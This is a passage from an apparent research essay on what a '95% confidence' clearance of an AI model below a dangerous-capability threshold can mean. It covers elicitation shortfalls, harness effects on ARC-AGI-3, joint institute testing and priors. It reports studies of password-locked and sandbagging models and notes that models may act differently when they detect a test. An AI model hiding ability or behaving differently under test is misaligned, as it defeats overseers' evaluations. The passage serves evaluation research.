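| One tenth | 1% | 299 |

If f is correct and the developer compares u/f instead of u with the threshold, longer tests no longer make false clearance more likely. This works only if f is above zero. If the model needs a tool that the test lacks, it may fail every run however capable it is, and more runs won't help.

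### How large shortfalls have been

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a checklist for elicitation. It includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, trying the known prompting techniques and recording what failed as well as what worked. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likens the gains from elicitation to those from 5 to 20 times as much training compute. The checklist makes experiments easier to compare but doesn't supply a bound. UK AISI describes current methods as often inconsistent and "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

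Researchers at the institute later measured one source of the shortfall, the amount of computing a model may use during a test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 ± 11.0 percentage points, although they used only 12 problems. The gain was 11.9 ± 10.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and 0.3 ± 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test whose usual budget is already large.

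Scores that stop rising with extra computing may not give an upper bound on a model's capability, because another method of elicitation can still improve the results. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget of 10 million added only 0.3 points. But when McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit several answers and counted the best one, the share of attempts with an above-median answer rose by 14.2 points. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models that the institute tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

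Other changes in method have had larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, another software test, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

The effect can be large even when the testers are careful. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with people. In September 2026, the foundation that runs the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The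 better result cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so the amount spent on a test is a poor guide to the shortfall.

ARC Prize had a good reason to use the Standard harness, which treats models from every company alike, but a test that compares models fairly can still understate what a model can do. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

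OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on settings that retain reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show an effect in the same direction.

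The lower score is 63% of the higher one for Astra, 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All three shares are below two thirds, the level at which a long enough test will clear a model whose full success rate is 15%. The typical shortfall may be smaller, because these tests don't measure dangerous abilities and people are more likely to publish large gaps than small ones. But each share is relative to the best method so far, and a better method could show that the share was lower unless the higher score is already close to the maximum, as Astra's is.

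### Models with a known shortfall

Researchers can test how well elicitation works by building models that underperform by a known amount. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) did this by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then trying to recover the ability without the password.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and the other tried to identify those two. One of the two models scored 13 points lower on hacking exercises than it could have. Changing the prompt raised its score by 8 points, and training it on a single correct solution raised it by about 35. This kind of training fully recovered the hidden ability in both models. *The Elicitation Game* likewise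 found that further training worked better than prompting.

This is the best evidence that a developer could defend a bound. A developer who trains the model on correct solutions and sees no improvement has some reason to think little remains hidden. But Taylor and colleagues had only two such models in the main contest, both made from the same original model, and they offer no statistical guarantees. They also warn that hidden ability may be easier to recover when researchers hid it on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* adds that further training doesn't help estimate the gains from tools or the software built around a model.

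The 35 points are also hard to interpret, because the model had hidden only 13. Training must have added skills or uncovered ability that the model's makers hadn't found. Some of the honest models improved by about 10 points too. So before setting a bound, the developer has to decide whether an ability that appears after a little training counts as the model's own.

Developers can also reduce the shortfall, but this uses up test tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes, recommends improving prompts on one set of tasks and reporting results from another (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Otherwise the developer may tune the prompts to the test tasks and overstate what the model can do. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final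 test. With 100 tasks, that leaves 20 to 30. If the model fails all 20 tasks, run once each, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 13.9%, which is too high to clear the model. Failing all 30 lowers the limit only to 9.5%. A developer who allows for a test that draws out only half the model's ability needs 59 final tasks, or about 200 to 300 in total.

### Whether a bound holds for the next model

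A developer rarely has time to measure the shortfall thoroughly for each new model, and may want to reuse an earlier figure. If OpenAI had taken the 25-point gain for GPT-5.6 Sol as a bound for Astra, Astra's 62.7% would have implied a full score of at most 87.7%, but the better harness gave 99.9%. The two gains come from different sets of games, so the comparison is rough. A bound based on the ratio of the two harnesses' scores would have held, since the weaker harness gave 35% of the better harness's score for Sol and 63% for Astra. But that bound would have excluded nothing, because 62.7% divided by 0.35 is more than 100%.

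McFadyen and colleagues found a reason for such failures. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving as their budgets grew. A test with a fixed budget may therefore understate each generation's capability by more than the last one's, and a bound on the bias taken from an older model will tend to be too small for a newer one.

The case for the fixed-bias reading is the same as for the factory that relies on one laboratory, because people face the risk from this particular model. However, we can't establish a bound that holds against every possible elicitation method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much elicitation is enough. It aims for the level of enhancement a motivated bad actor would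 carry out.

That aim makes the problem more manageable. UK AISI already uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers who differ in skill, knowledge and computing power. A developer could defend a bound on what a small team could elicit in a month with today's methods, but would have to revise it when methods improve. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have sometimes drawn out unsuspected abilities long after a model's release. A developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) cannot take the model back when the bound fails.

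### A record of past clearances

Under the average-coverage reading, the claim is that at least 95% of the models a procedure clears are below the threshold, so a developer doesn't need a bound for this model. A record of earlier clearances could support the claim if somebody had checked each one. By the zero-success formula, 59 correct clearances in a row would give 95% confidence that at least 95% of such clearances are correct. No developer or institute appears to have published such a record.

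A record would also be hard to interpret. Evaluators learn that a clearance was false when somebody gets the model to perform the dangerous task. If nobody does, either the clearance was right or nobody tried hard enough. The known failures are therefore a lower bound on the total, as with unnoticed biases in physical measurements. To check properly, evaluators would have to retest each cleared model after, say, two years, with the best methods available by then.

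A perfect record could also come from easy cases. Suppose a procedure draws out only a fifth of a model's ability and has correctly cleared 59 models whose full success rate was 1%. With 29 runs, it still has a 41% chance of clearing a model whose full rate is 15%. Early models are usually far below a threshold and later ones approach it, so the record would consist mostly of cases where almost any test gives the right answer. A regulator who knows that the new model is close to the threshold can tell that it belongs to a subset of cases to which the 95% doesn't apply.

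The population also changes as testers adopt new prompts and tools, which can make their old record too pessimistic, while newer models gain more from methods the testers haven't tried. The International Network also warns that a model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, even if its output doesn't mention the test. If this becomes more common, the shortfall could grow while the test procedure and its record stay the same.

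Outsiders can check average coverage. A regulator who receives hundreds of clearances could retest a random sample and count the failures, whatever the developers believed. That is a good reason to start a record, but it doesn't justify a 95% claim now. The 5% of clearances that fail are also likely to include those for the most capable models, where a failure is more serious.

### Several evaluators testing one model

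Evaluators can learn something about the spread of shortfalls faster if several of them test the same model, as laboratories do when they weigh the same object. National AI institutes have run joint tests since 2024, when, according to NIST, the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. A wider group also ran a pilot exercise, and NIST reports its first finding as "Small methodological differences can have a large impact". Such differences include the model version, the benchmark implementation and quantization, which means storing the model's numbers with less precision.

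Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that Australia and Japan repeated some of the tests in the second exercise to see whether the computing environment affected the results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested two models on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages and included a separate set of cybersecurity tests. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah and colleagues mainly studied how to run such tests, so their exercise is a poor source for the spread τ.

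The institutes of Singapore and South Korea came closer to a comparison between laboratories. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report that the two institutes agreed on 12 tasks and the main features of the scoring, but built their test environments separately to see whether doing so affected the findings. None of the three AI agents they tested completed every task both correctly and safely. The tasks were routine, such as handling refunds without leaking customers' data, so a τ from these tests wouldn't apply to dangerous abilities.

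Even a good τ would have to be used differently here. Laboratories can average their results, but weak elicitation only lowers a score, so the highest of several results is usually the most informative, once the evaluators have allowed for chance and for prompts tuned to the test tasks. Suppose each evaluator has a 50% chance of under-eliciting and clearing a dangerous model. If five evaluators work independently, the chance that all of them clear it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all five use the same prompts and tools, it is still 50%.

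Shared guidance can therefore lead evaluators to agree on a wrong result. The International Network partly avoids this problem by distinguishing how answers are scored, which should always be comparable, from how testers obtain them. When the aim is to find out what a model can do, testers should look for the conditions under which it performs best. For a threshold claim, institutes would do well to agree on the tasks and scoring, deliberately use different elicitation methods, and keep their results secret from one another until the end.

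### A prior on the shortfall

A developer who reads the 95% as degree of belief can use the 29 runs without a bound or a record, but has to state a prior for the shortfall. Suppose, as before, that a dangerous model succeeds 15% of the time under full elicitation and an acceptable one 5%. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the test draws out everything and a 10% chance that it draws out only a fifth, whichever kind of model it is. The probability of 29 failures is then

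- 0.9 × 0.85²⁹ + 0.1 × 0.97²⁹ = 4.9% for a dangerous model
- 0.9 × 0.95²⁹ + 0.1 × 0.99²⁹ = 27.8% for an acceptable one

The clean result divides the odds of danger by 27.8/4.9, or 5.6. A developer who started at even odds should be 85% sure that the model is acceptable, or 96% sure if they had no doubt about the elicitation. The table shows how this probability changes with the chance of full elicitation and with the developer's belief before the test.

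| Chance that elicitation was full | Starting from 20% sure | Starting from 50% sure | Starting from 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 96% | 99% |
| 95% | 68% | 90% | 97% |
| 90% | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 50% | 37% | 70% | 90% |
| 0% | 31% | 64% | 88% |

People who see the same 29 failures can end up anywhere from 31% to 99% sure of the claim. If the developer starts at even odds, they reach 95% only if they were already 99.2% sure of full elicitation.

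A small doubt about the elicitation has a large effect because the clean result also increases it. Both kinds of model are more likely to fail every run if the elicitation is weak, so the failures are evidence of weak elicitation. In the example with a 10% doubt and even odds, the chance that the test drew out only a fifth rises to 35%. Weighing an object of unknown mass did not change the belief about the balance's bias, but the failures change the belief about the elicitation because the developer has some idea in advance of how often a model should succeed.

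More runs don't always help. Suppose the 10% doubt is that the test lacks a necessary tool, without which every model fails. A developer who started at even odds should be 74% sure that the model is acceptable after 29 failures, but only 51% sure after 100. With the tool, even an acceptable model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 100 runs. The missing tool is therefore much the most likely explanation, and failures on a test without the tool are no evidence about the model. If acceptable models can't do the task at all, the developer's confidence rises with more failures but never exceeds 91%.

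Kaur's positive controls could provide evidence for the prior. But it would take almost 400 controls, all fully elicited, to show with 95% confidence that the test fully elicits 99.2% of similar models.

### Expert judgement and safety cases

Without that many controls, the prior has to come largely from expert judgement. Taylor and colleagues provide some evidence of how good that judgement is. After 160 hours with the five models in the contest, the testers gave a probability that each was hiding ability. They gave over 90% for all three honest models and 25% for one of the two that were hiding it, so they were right about only one of the five. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they were right about two. The contest was harsh, because the other team was trying to mislead them, and the rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate their probabilities. But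 the testers were specialists and knew that some models might be hiding ability. Given the overconfidence that psychologists have found in calibration studies, a claim of 99.2% certainty about elicitation needs more support than experience.

Developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kaur describes research on safety cases as asking whether different kinds of evidence together justify a deployment. Doubts about the separate parts accumulate. Suppose the clearance depends on the test statistics, the bound on the shortfall and the assumption that the test tasks represent the real danger. If the developer is 95% sure of each part and the doubts are independent, they should be only 86% sure of all three. To be 95% sure overall, they need to be about 98.3% sure of each. For the statistics, this takes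 39 clean runs instead of 29, but more runs don't make the developer surer of the other two parts.

Additional evidence may also be less independent than it seems. Kaur considers a model that follows a single strategy once it has inferred that it is being tested. All its test results then depend on that strategy, so adding more tests can provide only limited information about the model, and even five different kinds of test could share the same weakness. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests, such as information about how its makers trained it, would be more useful.

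The best argument for the degree-of-belief reading is that a developer has to decide now, about one model, with whatever evidence exists. Neither of the other readings gives a probability for that model. The main objection is that the developer chooses the prior and also wants to release the model. Publishing a table like the one above partly answers this objection, because regulators can then start from their own beliefs, though they still have to decide which row to use.

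### What each reading allows a developer to write

Under the fixed-bias reading, the claim has to state the bound on the bias and the attacker it applies to. After 59 runs without a success, a developer could write, "If our elicitation drew out at least half of what a small team could achieve in a month with current methods, we are 95% confident that such a team would succeed less than 10% of the time on tasks like these." Developers could make this claim today, and critics would know which assumption to dispute. If someone showed that a small team could triple the model's score, the claim would no longer apply.

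A claim based on average coverage has to describe the procedure's record: "Our procedure has cleared 59 models. Other evaluators retested them two years later and found none at or above the threshold. We are 95% confident that at least 95% of the models it clears are below the threshold, provided that future models resemble these." Nobody can make this claim until such a record exists, and the developer would still have to explain why the new model resembles the earlier ones.

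A claim stated as a degree of belief should say whose belief it is and what prior it rests on. For example, a developer could write, "We consider it 85% probable that this model is below the threshold. Before the test, we gave even odds that it was below and a 90% chance that our elicitation was complete." The stated prior doesn't justify 95%. To claim that figure, the developer would have to defend either 99.2% certainty that the elicitation was complete or more favourable starting odds.

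The claim "95% confidence that this model is below the threshold" leaves out the conditions that all three statements need. A developer who can't complete any of the three statements can still write, as OpenAI did about Astra, that they "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold, and apply the safeguards.
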